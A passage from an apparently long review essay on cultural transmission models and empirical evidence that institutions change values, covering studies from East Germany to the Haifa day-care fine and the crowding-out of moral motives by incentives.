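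How hard they try depends on what would happen if they did nothing. A parent whose group makes up 20% of the population has an 80% chance of losing her child to the other trait. For a majority parent, the chance is only 20%, because the rest of society will probably do the job for him. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, give a simple version of this choice. If achieving a success rate of τ costs a parent τ²/2, the best choice for a parent with A is

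τ_A = (1 − *q*)Δ_A,

where Δ_A is how much better she thinks it is for her child to have A than B. Bisin and Verdier call Δ "cultural intolerance".

The success rates of 0.5 and 0.1 follow from this rule if Δ_A is 0.625 and Δ_B is 0.5. As A spreads, its parents can relax, while parents with B have more to worry about. When A reaches 0.264, the success rates become 0.46 and 0.13, and the next generation's share is about 0.33. Growth stops when both groups succeed equally often, at

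*q* = Δ_A/(Δ_A + Δ_B),

or about 0.56. The population will approach this mixture from any starting point at which both traits exist. In simple models where the better-paying trait always spreads, by contrast, everyone ends up with the same one.

This model explains lasting diversity better than it explains why small minorities stay small. With equal costs, a group can remain at 20% only if its parents care a quarter as much as majority parents about passing on their trait. Yet small religious communities that have lasted for centuries are often known for the effort they put into raising their children. Such communities may also lose members in ways the model omits, or face higher costs. Both explanations are plausible, but either would mean that the simple formula cannot predict the size of a real minority.

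### When diversity does not last

In their 2023 survey, Bisin and Verdier describe several conditions under which one trait can drive out another. The most important is that some traits are worth more when many people have them. A language, for example, is less useful to a child when fewer people speak it. Parents in a shrinking minority may then make less effort to pass their language on, which makes the minority shrink faster.

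Parents may also misjudge how common their values are. In a model by Sebastiano Della Lena and Fabrizio Panebianco, minority parents who overestimate their group's size put too little effort into passing on their values, while majority parents who underestimate theirs put in too much. If the majority's error is large enough, the minority's values disappear.

With three traits, moderates can lose out to extremists. Suppose a third of the population is left-wing, a third centrist and a third right-wing. Parents mind by 0.3 if their child moves one step away from them, and extremists mind by 0.6 if their child moves to the opposite extreme. Both kinds of extremist then succeed in instilling their own views with probability ⅓ × 0.3 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.3, and centrists with probability ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.2. Jiabin Wu and Hanzhe Zhang proved that the centre eventually vanishes whenever extremists mind the opposite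 extreme at least twice as much as they mind the centre. This happens because centrist parents have less to fear, even though nobody in the model has become more extreme or found a better argument for an extreme position.

Conformism favours common values, while parental effort favours rare ones. Which matters more probably depends on the value. Bowles reports that ethnic groups keep distinct tastes in food over time, even though parents pass on their own tastes only weakly. Conformism explains this more easily than parental effort does. For religion, which many parents work hard to pass on, Bisin and Verdier's model of parental effort seems more promising.

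### When values also shape institutions

People's values affect which institutions they will support or tolerate, so institutions and values can change together. Besley and Persson (2018) model this for democracy in *Democratic Values and Institutions*. Some citizens are "concerned", meaning that they value democratic rights in themselves and will sometimes protest to get them. The rest are passive. The rulers in each generation prefer autocracy, but a protest is more likely to bring them down when more citizens are concerned. They therefore choose autocracy when few citizens are concerned and democracy when many are.

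Institutions in turn affect how many citizens are concerned. Concerned citizens take satisfaction in living under democracy and suffer under autocracy, and the young tend to copy people who are doing well psychologically. Suppose, to simplify the model, that concern brings a citizen a gain of 1 under democracy and a loss of 2 under autocracy. Concern then spreads only if the chance of democracy is above two thirds. Suppose also that this chance rises steadily from zero when 20% of citizens are concerned to 100% when 80% are, so that it reaches two thirds at 60%. A country that starts with 61% of citizens concerned will end up as a lasting democracy, and one that starts with 59% will end up as a lasting autocracy.

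Besley and Persson suggest that the parliamentary systems of Nigeria, Sudan, Somalia and Uganda may have broken down within a decade because these countries acquired democratic institutions before enough of their citizens held democratic values. This explanation fits the cases, but so would others, such as poverty or the borders that colonial powers drew.

In *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions*, Bisin and Verdier (2024) apply similar reasoning to a society in which an elite taxes the workers. Some of the elite are aristocrats, who value leisure so highly that they never work, and the rest are bourgeois, who share the workers' preferences. The government cannot promise in advance to keep taxes low, so workers expect high taxes and make less effort. The bourgeoisie may therefore want to give workers some power over taxes. Lower taxes shrink the income that supports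 aristocratic leisure, so aristocratic parents have less reason to pass on their way of life. The bourgeoisie then grows, which makes the elite still more willing to share power.

This process may never begin if the elite starts out with too much power. Workers close to starvation must work harder when taxes rise. If a worker needs 1 unit of food to survive, a tax of 50% forces him to produce 2 and hand over 1. A tax of 60% forces him to produce 2.5 and hand over 1.5. The elite then has little reason to limit taxes, and the society can stay poor and autocratic indefinitely. A society that starts with a larger bourgeoisie is more likely to escape.

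Bisin and Verdier use a "cultural multiplier" to measure how much changing values add to a reform's effect. If a reform would shift political power by 10 percentage points with values held fixed, but shifts it by 15 once values have adjusted, the multiplier is 0.5. The multiplier is negative when changing values weaken the reform. This happens in another of their examples, where some citizens have a civic culture that leads them to watch officials for corruption. That culture spreads when ordinary people have more political power, but when more citizens keep watch, there is less need to give them formal power.

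Expectations can matter as well as starting points. In an earlier paper, *A model of cultural transmission, voting and political ideology*, Bisin and Verdier (2000) modelled parents who pass on tastes for goods that the government provides by majority vote. In their model, the same society could follow several paths, each of which comes about because people expect it. For instance, parents who value public parks might stop encouraging that taste if they expect voters to reject spending on parks, and their children would then help vote it down.

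A society can also settle in a state where everyone is poorer than necessary. Bowles (2011), in *A cultural-institutional market failure*, assumes that wider use of markets weakens civic values such as honesty and generosity to strangers, and that people rely more on markets when they trust each other less, because markets work tolerably well even among selfish people. The society settles where the extent of markets and the level of civic values are each steady, given the other.

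Bowles supposes that, given existing civic values, people choose between markets and other arrangements in the way that maximises total income. A slight restriction on markets would then, by itself, lower income by almost nothing, just as a small step from the top of a smooth hill loses almost no height. But it would also strengthen civic values, which make exchange easier, so income would rise overall. People do not make this change themselves because nobody who signs a contract considers its effect on other people's values. The argument assumes that markets weaken civic values. If markets strengthened them, the same reasoning would favour more markets.

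### Gradual and sudden change

In *Culture, Institutions, and Social Equilibria*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2025) object that models like Bisin and Verdier's allow only gradual change. In these models, the next generation's values depend on the present distribution of values, so even a huge shock can alter the speed and direction of change but cannot make the share of people with a trait jump. But American attitudes to gay marriage changed within about a decade.

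Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish the elements of a culture from the way people connect them. The elements may last for centuries while the connections change quickly. In seventeenth-century England, supporters of the Stuart kings appealed to the Bible and old English traditions to justify the divine right of kings. Their opponents appealed to the same sources to justify government by popular consent, an idea that caught on quickly in parts of the population. Taiwan is now a democracy, and the Confucian idea of "the Way" remains central to people's attitudes there, although many had thought it suited only to hierarchy.

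Some cultures can make such changes more easily than others. An abstract idea like the Way can fit with many kinds of politics, but traditional Indian ideas about purity, religious duty and occupation were so closely tied to caste that people could hardly change one without changing the others.

Sudden changes of this kind may not require anyone's fundamental values to change. Someone who has always valued fairness may come to think that fairness includes letting gay couples marry. If most rapid changes are like this, the gradual models may still be roughly right about fundamental values, and wrong mainly about the attitudes people derive from them.

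### Where reasons would enter

Acemoglu and Robinson describe people who try to convince each other, but in the formal models of Bowles, Besley and Persson, and Bisin and Verdier, nobody adopts a value because of an argument for it. Bisin and Verdier acknowledge that most work in their field studies one trait at a time and ignores how traits combine to create new meanings. These models also include who has a trait, but usually not how firmly they hold it. A citizen who would go to prison for democracy and one who would only sign a petition may both count as holding democratic values.

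One could add persuasion to Bowles's model by increasing *r_x* when there is a convincing argument for *x*, but a catchy slogan that won over as many people would have the same effect. How many copies a trait leaves does not depend on whether anyone had a good reason to copy it. Besley and Persson's citizens likewise give up democratic values under autocracy because those values make them miserable, not because they find fault with democracy.

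Reflection is also missing, since parents with imperfect empathy never consider whether their own values might be mistaken. Some later models let children choose their own identity, but the children weigh economic prospects and peer pressure, not whether their parents were right. In the basic model, a child who rejects her parents' values has always copied another adult. The model therefore can't account for a woman who grows up among slaveholders, has never met anyone who opposes slavery, and concludes by herself that it is wrong. If nobody holds a value, *q* is zero and stays at zero, so a new value can never appear. Adding random variation, like mutation in biology, would allow new values to appear, but only by chance.

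## Evidence that institutions change what people value

The models of cultural transmission show how institutions could change values, but not whether they have done so. To find out, researchers need to compare people who came under an institution with similar people who did not. They also need to apply Bowles's test by observing both groups where the institution's own rewards and penalties do not apply. Similar groups are hard to find because people usually choose their jobs, schools and neighbourhoods, so people in different institutions often had different values to begin with.

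The best studies therefore use cases in which people's values did not determine who came under the institution. Researchers sometimes arrange this with a lottery. More often a government does it unintentionally, for example by changing a rule in one province before another, which social scientists call a natural experiment.

### East and West Germany

Between 1945 and 1990, some Germans lived under communism and others under a market economy. The border between them depended on Allied bargaining and on where the Allied armies stood at the end of the war, not on what kind of state Germans wanted. The two systems differed greatly. In 1988, the average university graduate in the East took home 15% more than a manual worker, compared with 70% in the West.

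Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used Germany's division to test whether living under communism changes what people want from the state. They drew on an annual survey of the same German households. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should provide financial security for families and for people who are unemployed, sick, old or in need of care. They had about 7,000 sets of answers from East Germans and 11,400 from West Germans. They classified people as East or West German by where they had lived before reunification, even if they had since moved.

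In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to answer "only the state" or "mostly the state". Their old government had been gone for seven years, so they had nothing to gain by agreeing with it.

Some of this difference has little to do with values. The East was poorer, and poorer regions gain more from public spending. According to *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, an NBER summary of the research, this accounts for about a third of the gap. East Germans were also more likely to believe that social conditions, rather than individual effort, determine how people's lives turn out. A West German who came to believe this might want more state support too, without caring any more about the unemployed than before. Part of what Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found is therefore a difference in beliefs, although they describe their subject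 as "intrinsic preferences".

The more serious objection is that the two populations may never have been alike. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the areas that became East and West Germany already differed on many social and economic measures before the war. The war and the occupying armies then affected the two sides differently, and a fifth of the East's population fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If those who fled were the ones who most disliked a powerful state, those who remained would have favoured the state more even if communism had not changed what anyone valued.

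Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had anticipated some of this. They found that average incomes in the two regions were almost identical before the war, though regions with equal incomes can still differ in other ways. They also argued that if migration explained the whole gap, each person's views should have stayed the same after reunification, but East Germans moved towards western views between 1997 and 2002. This shift is good evidence that institutions had some effect. But people who had always favoured a strong state could also have changed their minds after 1990, so the shift is better evidence that the new system influenced people than that the old one did.

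The gap was also larger among older people, who had spent longer under communism. Selective migration could have produced this pattern too, because the people who left before 1961 belonged to the older generations.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln predicted that the gap would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years if it kept closing at the same rate, but the convergence slowed. When interviewers asked the question again in 2017, individual East Germans had on average moved no closer to western views since 2002, and most of the convergence that did occur came from younger people replacing older ones. On support for the sick, the gap was still 9.8 percentage points, only 1.5 points smaller than 15 years earlier, and at that rate it would take almost another century to close.

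Young adults born after reunification also favoured the state more if their parents came from the East, wherever they themselves now lived. They had never experienced communism, so they probably acquired this attitude at home, which is consistent with Bisin and Verdier's model. Parents could transmit an institution's effects for generations, but they could also transmit a regional difference that was older than communism.

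### New textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high-school textbooks, starting in different provinces in different years. One purpose was to change what students thought. An author of the new politics textbook wrote that it would "influence an entire generation of young people". The government wanted students to trust officials, see China as democratic in its own way, be wary of unrestrained markets, identify with a nation of many ethnic groups and care about the environment.

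Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. Students from the same province who had entered high school a year apart had sometimes studied entirely different textbooks. Cantoni and colleagues compared the change in attitudes between such year groups with the change in provinces that kept the same textbooks. If average trust in officials rose from 3.0 to 3.3 in a province that switched, and from 3.0 to 3.1 over the same period in one that did not, the estimated effect of the textbooks would be 0.2, because the other 0.1 would probably have happened anyway.

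The new textbooks changed several of the students' attitudes in the direction the government intended, by about 10 to 20% of a standard deviation. Students trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common, rated China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and non-governmental organisations stayed the same, so they did not become more trusting in general.

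Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people who adopted a view among those who would not otherwise have held it. If 40% of students would have trusted local officials anyway and a textbook raises this to 46%, the persuasion rate is 6 out of the remaining 60, or 10%. The median rate across their questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% on more than a quarter of the questions. Earlier research estimated a rate of 3 to 8% for the American television channel Fox News.

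Cantoni and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the students were simply repeating what they had learned to say. The students answered privately online, the questions did not resemble exam questions, and 65% of them gave local government a trust score of 3 or less out of 5. They had also left school up to four years earlier, and the effect was about as large for the older students as for the younger ones. So the attitudes outlasted the lessons and exams, although students at a Chinese state university were still subject to government influence.

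Many of the successful changes were in beliefs about wholly or largely factual questions, such as how often people have to pay bribes and whether officials deserve trust. The textbooks also gave students new information. The word "election" appears 120 times in the new politics textbooks and only twice in the old ones, and students who had used the new ones were more likely to know that certain local elections existed. Students also moved towards the government's position on some questions that were closer to values, such as whether ordinary people should have a say in choosing a village head.

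The textbooks failed to make students more willing to put the environment before economic growth. If anything, students who had used them were less willing, though the difference could be due to chance. The effects on national identity and on attitudes to ethnic minorities were also too small to distinguish from zero.

The evidence on behaviour is also mixed. Students who had used the new textbooks were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, which fits their greater distrust of markets. They were no more likely to have worked with minority students. Their political activity did not differ significantly either, though undergraduates in Beijing had few chances to vote.

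The study's main weakness is its sample. Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates took part, and they were among the best students in the country. Researchers later went round the dormitories and persuaded 347 of 446 students who had ignored the first survey to complete it on paper. The effects had the same sign as before in 8 of 12 categories, but the results on political behaviour and on the judgement of ordinary voters were quite different. The findings about trust in government therefore seem more secure than those about democracy.

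### Poor classmates in Delhi

In 2007 the government of Delhi ordered many private schools, including most of the city's elite ones, to reserve a fifth of new admissions for children from poor households. Until then, nearly all the pupils at the elite schools had been rich. Pupils who had started there in 2006 went through school with other rich children, while those a year below them had poor classmates from preschool onwards. A few elite schools were exempt because of who owned their land, and a few others complied a year late.

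In *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, Rao (2019) studied 2,364 rich pupils in 17 of these schools, mostly aged about seven to eleven. He compared year groups within each school and used the exempt and late schools to allow for differences due to age.

Rao gave each child ten rupees to divide with an anonymous child at another school. The recipient could never repay them, so this resembles the test that would show whether the villager's own concern for others had changed. Children without poor classmates gave 27% to a poor recipient and 22% to a rich one. Having poor classmates raised these shares by 12 and 5 percentage points, respectively. Greater sympathy for the poor would not explain why the children also gave more to the rich, so Rao concludes that their general sense of fairness had changed.

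Having poor classmates also raised the share of rich pupils who gave up two weekend afternoons to make greeting cards for a charity, from 24% to 37%.

In another experiment, Rao measured how much prize money the children would give up to avoid a poor teammate. The children watched others sprint, then chose a partner for a relay race and spent time with them. Some had to choose between a fast poor child and a slower rich one. Only 6% chose the slower rich child when the prize was 500 rupees, about a month's pocket money for the older pupils, but almost a third did when it was 50 rupees. Rao estimated that children without poor classmates would give up about 35 rupees to avoid a poor teammate, compared with less than 3 rupees for children with poor classmates.

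The exempt schools were few and hard to get into, so parents who disliked the policy could not easily have chosen them instead. Rao also compared children within the same classroom. In ten of the schools, teachers formed small study groups by the alphabetical order of first names, so a child called Rahul might be grouped with a poor classmate called Rajesh. Children whose names fell next to a poor child's were more generous than their classmates, but only in the schools that used the alphabet to form groups.

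Copying does not easily explain why the rich children became more generous, because poor pupils gave away less in the experiments than rich ones did. In Bowles's model, children copy traits that are common or that benefit those who have them, and neither seems to apply here. Working with poor children may instead have made the rich ones aware of needs they had not noticed, or used to sharing with people unlike themselves.

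The change extended beyond the classroom, to strangers and to a race with children from other schools. But Rao measured it while the children were still in the schools that had caused it, so he could not tell whether it would last into adulthood. He also warns that elite schools in Delhi are unusual. Other evidence on contact is consistent with his results, though it mostly concerns prejudice rather than generosity. Rao cites a review of 27 experiments that randomly assigned people to meet members of another group. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations.

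### A mentor for a year

In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2020) used a lottery to decide which children from disadvantaged families would have a mentor for a year, and studied the children after the mentoring had ended. The mentors came from Balu und Du, a German programme in which volunteers, mostly university students, spend an afternoon a week with a primary-school child.

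Kosse and colleagues measured prosociality, meaning concern for other people, by combining experiments on sharing with questions about trust and mothers' reports of how helpful their children were. Before the mentoring programme, children from poorer families scored lower than children from richer ones. Mentoring raised their scores, and mentored children still scored higher than unmentored children two years later.

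This is the cleanest design of the four because a lottery decided who had a mentor. The measure is weaker, because mothers knew whether their child had a mentor and may have expected to see an improvement. Johannes Abeler, Armin Falk and Fabian Kosse later avoided this problem in *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty* (2021) by testing the children's honesty directly. About four years after the programme ended, the mentored children were more honest than the others.

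Mentoring shows that a modest change in a child's surroundings can affect how the child treats others years after the mentoring ends. But mentoring is a relationship with one person, and few people would call it an institution like a school or a state.

### Markets and competition

Adam Smith thought commerce civilised people, while Karl Marx thought it alienated them. The evidence since then is hard to interpret because the studies of people with long experience of markets have weak designs, and the best-designed study covers only a few minutes of competition.

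The best-known comparison is *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), in which a team led by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. People tended to offer more in societies where making a living required more cooperation. They also tended to offer more in societies that traded more in markets, which is the opposite of what one would expect if markets made people selfish.

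People may make generous offers in this game only because they fear a refusal. In a second round of studies, published in 2010, Henrich's team therefore also used a game in which the other player cannot refuse. People in communities that bought more of their food, rather than growing or hunting it, still gave more.

But nobody assigned these societies to markets at random. People who already treated strangers fairly may have found it easier to trade, or some third factor may have encouraged both. In the first study, people's own involvement in markets also predicted little about how they played, which fits poorly with the idea that trading itself teaches fairness. Some of the differences between societies may come from how players understood the games. When Orma herders in Kenya played a game about contributing to a common fund, they named it after harambee, their custom of collecting money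 for projects such as a new school, and may have followed its rules.

In 1981, squatters occupied land outside Buenos Aires. The government later offered to compensate the legal owners. Some accepted and others fought the offer in court, so some squatters obtained titles to their plots and their neighbours did not. The squatters had no influence over which owners accepted, which makes this a natural experiment on property rights. Rafael Di Tella, Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky found in *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007) that squatters with titles were more likely to think that money matters and that people can succeed on their own. These squatters still held their titles when surveyed, so the study cannot show whether their attitudes would survive losing the property.

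Laboratory experiments can establish causation. In a well-known one on markets, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market, but later experiments with other designs gave conflicting results. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) suspected that the differences in design were responsible. For *Competition and moral behavior*, they invited independent teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of them at once with 18,123 randomly assigned online participants.

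Overall, competition made behaviour slightly less moral (*d* = −0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.14 to −0.03). It had no clear effect in 36 of the 45 experiments, made behaviour less moral in seven, and made it more moral in two. The true effect varied so much between designs that a researcher who picked one at random could expect a result anywhere from −0.48 to 0.31. In the half of the designs that the teams rated most highly, the average effect was not clearly different from zero.

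Many of these experiments provide little evidence about values in any case, because in 26 of the 45 designs moral behaviour affected a participant's chance of winning. In one such design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competitive group earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. The bonus raised the reward for lying, so more lying would not show that anyone valued honesty less.

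Other designs did not link moral behaviour to winning. In one, participants raced to position sliders on a screen and, after the race, decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in results between the two kinds of design, though they had too few of each to detect a modest one.

Losing may affect honesty more than competing does. The Conversation (2023) describes one team's experiment, in which participants competed at guessing numbers. The losers became more dishonest afterwards (*d* = −0.34), while the winners did not change. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, and nobody had yet repeated it.

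The online competitions show that researchers should not draw conclusions about markets from any single experiment, including the mouse experiment. But these were contests of a few minutes between strangers, so they cannot show how a career in a competitive trade changes people.

### How stable are adult attitudes?

Repeated interviews with the same adults suggest that people's values do not always shift when their circumstances change. People often give different answers from one interview to the next, but many of these changes do not last.

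In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey devised a test to distinguish lasting changes of mind from temporary variation in people's answers. Suppose a woman rates her support for a policy at 3 out of 7 in one interview and 5 two years later. If she has changed her mind for good, the best guess for her third interview is 5. But if she has a settled view, and her answers vary around it with her mood or the day's news, both answers are equally good guides, and the best guess is their average, 4.

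For each question, Kiley and Vaisey predicted people's third answer from the first two:

*y*₃ = α + β[φ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)*y*₁].

Here *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are a person's answers in order, β measures how well earlier answers predict later ones, and φ is the second answer's share of the weight in predicting the third. If changes last, φ is 1, because the first answer adds nothing to the prediction once the second is known, and if people always return to a settled level, φ is ½. Telling these cases apart requires answers from many people, because one person's third answer might reflect a passing fluctuation.

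They applied the test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour that the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asked the same people three times between 2006 and 2014. For most questions, the results were closer to settled views than to lasting change. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and for public behaviour and high-profile issues than for private attitudes. Gay marriage was a high-profile issue in those years, so the rapid change in American opinion about it may not be typical.

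The test would miss an event that moved everyone's answers by the same amount, because α would change and φ would not. It also covers only about four years of each person's life, and most of the people in the survey lived under much the same institutions throughout. Kiley and Vaisey's result therefore shows that adults' views seldom change lastingly in ordinary times, but not that they would stay the same after a change of regime. This fits the German survey, in which East Germans moved towards western views while the new system was still fairly new to them and then largely stopped.

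### Age, length of exposure and kind of value

| Influence | Age at the time | How long it lasted | Measured after it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| East German communism | all ages | up to 45 years | yes, 7 years or more |
| Chinese textbooks | about 15 to 18 | 3 years | yes, up to 4 years |
| Delhi classmates | from about 4 | 4 to 5 years | no |
| German mentors | primary school | 1 year | yes, 2 years or more |
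| Online competitions | mostly young adults | minutes | in some designs |

The studies that found lasting changes mostly involved either children and teenagers or decades of exposure. Young people may be easier to influence, and Kiley and Vaisey's results give this some support, but no one has compared children and adults who spent the same length of time in the same institution. In Germany the gap was widest among the old, which suggests that long exposure can also matter, unless selective migration caused the gap.

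Close contact may matter as much as the amount of time spent together. A mentored child spent only one afternoon a week with the mentor. In Delhi, pupils worked in small groups for about an hour a day, yet Rao estimated that having a poor child in one's group accounted for 38% of the increase in generosity to the poor and 70% of the increase in willingness to attend a play date with poor children.

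The Chinese textbooks changed students' opinions of officials and markets, which most teenagers know largely secondhand, but lessons about national unity had no clear effect on attitudes to ethnic minorities. In Delhi, sharing a classroom with poor children did change how rich children treated them. Perhaps instruction works best on opinions about things people know secondhand, and personal contact works best on how people treat each other. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in so many other ways. A better test would be an experiment that gave some pupils lessons about another group and seated others next to one of its members.

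Most of these studies also show which view people hold but not how firmly they hold it. Rao's relay race is an exception, because the children had to accept a smaller chance of winning if they acted on their prejudice. The Germans in the survey could call for a generous state without paying for it, so their answers do not show how much more tax they would have paid for one.

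## When rewards and fines weaken or strengthen values

Institutions influence behaviour most directly by rewarding or punishing it. Economists usually assume that a fine makes an act less common by raising its cost, without changing people's values. But a reward or penalty can also weaken people's moral or social motivation for the behaviour (crowding out) or strengthen it (crowding in).

### A fine for late parents

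The best-known example comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. They closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini counted late collections for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents who came more than ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, while a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, and the count continued for four more.

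| Average late collections per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose over several weeks, roughly doubled, and did not fall when the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini give two main explanations and say they cannot choose between them. The first is that the fine changed what parents expected the manager to do. Their contract did not mention lateness, so they may have feared that she would eventually expel a child. A small fine suggested that she would do nothing worse, and parents could go on believing this after she withdrew it. The second is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, but came to see it as a service they could buy once it had a price.

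The first explanation fits the gradual rise, since parents may have been testing how much lateness the centre would accept. The second needs an extra assumption to explain why parents did not become considerate again after the fine ended, and Gneezy and Rustichini suggest a norm of "once a commodity, always a commodity". A change in beliefs explains the persistent lateness at least as well as a change in values does. Nobody asked the parents what they believed, or checked whether they had become less considerate elsewhere.

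### Triggering a motive or teaching one

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, distinguish two ways an incentive can affect motives. People have several motives, such as generosity, spite and self-interest, and an incentive may change which of them a situation brings out. This effect should disappear when the incentive does. An incentive may also change which motives people acquire, and that effect can last for decades.

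In their own example, both moved to Italy and began eating much more pasta. This would pass Bowles's test for a changed preference, and so be endogenous in the strict sense, only if they kept eating pasta after returning home. If they went back to potatoes, living in Italy had only brought out a taste that depended on being there.

A model by Sung-Ha Hwang and Bowles shows how payments could affect which values people learn from each other. Someone who sees a neighbour give up a Saturday to clean the park can infer that he is public-spirited. If the council pays him, he may have done it for the money. Suppose 60% of people are public-spirited, but payment leads observers to mistake a quarter of them for people who only want the money. Observers will then think that only 45% are public-spirited. If the young tend to copy whichever trait seems more common, this will now work against public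 spirit, even though nobody has yet become more selfish. But payment also makes up for some of what public-spirited people give up, which helps public spirit spread. The overall effect could therefore go either way.

### When a payment backfires

A simplified version of an equation in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2009), an earlier draft of the review, shows when a payment reduces the behaviour it rewards. Suppose a woman decides how many hours to spend cleaning the park, and each hour is more tiring than the last. If *a* hours of work cost her ½*a*² in effort, one more hour costs about *a*, and she stops when that equals what she gains from it. Without payment, she works

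*a* = *b* + *v*

hours, where *b* is her own benefit from a cleaner park and *v* is her moral motivation. With a payment of *s* per hour, she works

*a* = *b* + *s* + *v*(1 − *c* − *ms*).

A payment of *s* adds *s* directly to a person's motivation. It also reduces her moral motivation, *v*, by a fraction *c* whatever its size, and by a further fraction *m* for each unit of pay. The payment reduces her total motivation when *s* is less than *v*(*c* + *ms*), the moral motivation lost.

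In this invented example, *b* is 2 and *v* is 10.

| Payment per hour | Hours with no crowding out | Hours if any payment removes 40% of moral motivation | Hours if each unit of pay removes 5% | Hours if each unit of pay removes 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 10 | 13 | 11.6 |
| 6 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 10.8 |

If a payment of any size removes 40% of a person's moral motivation, a small payment backfires but a large one works. If each unit of pay removes 12% of that motivation, raising the pay only makes matters worse.

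The same payment can make some people work more and others less. Someone with a moral motivation of 1 would work 3 hours unpaid. If a payment of 2 removed 40% of that motivation, he would work 4.6 hours, because he had so little motivation that losing 40% of it would reduce his hours by less than the payment increased them.

A payment can also raise contributions while crowding out moral motivation. Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala asked German students to contribute to a joint project, in some cases with a bonus for the largest contributor. Purely selfish students would have contributed 25 units with no bonus, 30 with a small one and 50 with a large one. The actual averages were 37, 38 and 53. Students contributed most with the large bonus, but the amount beyond what self-interest would explain fell from 12 units to 3.

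Crowding out can also be a reason for governments to pay more. In the table, 14 hours of work requires a payment of 2 without crowding out, but 6 if any payment removes 40% of moral motivation. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare this to a doctor who finds that a drug is weaker than he thought, and who may either stop prescribing it or increase the dose.

### Distrust, purchase and control

A reward or penalty may weaken a moral motive by revealing distrust or greed. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, one student, the investor, sent money to another, the trustee. The experimenters tripled the money, and the trustee decided how much to return. Some investors could threaten a fine for returning too little. Trustees returned less to investors who made this threat, and more to those who could have made it but did not. Only a third of investors chose not to threaten a fine, and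 they earned 50% more than the others. Threats reduced returns the most, by 38%, when the investor demanded most of the money. When the demand was modest, threats made no clear difference, so trustees seem to have objected more to greed than to the fine itself.

An incentive may also make a moral choice look like a purchase. Daniel Houser and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the investor did not always decide whether there would be a fine. When investors asked for a lot relative to the fine, trustees returned less whether or not the investor had chosen to threaten them. Houser and colleagues think trustees treated the fine as the price of being selfish. Distrust cannot explain the result, since a threat the investor did not choose is not a sign of distrust.

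Joseph Henrich's team found further signs that fines can weaken values in its second round of studies, which covered 15 societies. People first divided money with someone who could not refuse the split, and later did so again in front of an onlooker who could pay to fine them for giving too little. They gave clearly more with the onlooker in only two societies, and clearly less in four. Without the onlooker, followers of a world religion gave 23% more than other people, but with the onlooker this difference almost vanished. The possibility of a fine may have made their religious principles seem irrelevant. But everyone played the games in the same order, so playing the earlier games could also have affected how people played the later one.

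The remaining explanation is that people dislike feeling controlled. Children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but after an experimenter had rewarded them with a toy, they helped 40% less often. The toy probably didn't express distrust. Among adults, it is harder to separate a dislike of being controlled from a reaction to being distrusted. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had participants act as employers and workers, and let the employers impose a minimum amount of work. Workers did less when the employer imposed a minimum, but most of them also said that it showed distrust.

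Payment can also make a good deed weaker evidence of the giver's character, both to other people and, according to Bénabou and Tirole, to the giver. When Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked Swedish students to become blood donors, offering payment reduced the share of women who were willing from 52% to 30% but had no effect on men. The drop among women disappeared when students could give the money to charity instead.

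### Do the effects last?

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experimental studies with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. They list nine in which an effect outlasted the incentive or carried over into a different task. In one, Swiss students took part in a scheme that rewarded contributions to a common fund and penalised low ones. After it ended, they contributed 26% less than students who had never experienced it.

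Stephan Meier found something similar outside the laboratory, among 11,379 Swiss students who could donate to funds for needy students. More of them gave in a semester when their donations were matched. Afterwards, those who had been offered matching were less likely to give, and the scheme raised no more money overall.

These results are consistent with a change in values, but Bowles and Polanía-Reyes acknowledge that other explanations are usually possible. Players who have seen others act selfishly under an incentive may expect them to continue, and so contribute less themselves. An experiment lasting a few hours cannot show how people acquire values while growing up. The review also cannot be used to estimate how common crowding out is, because most of the experiments involved sharing or cooperation, where people had moral motives to lose.

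### Incentives that strengthen moral motives

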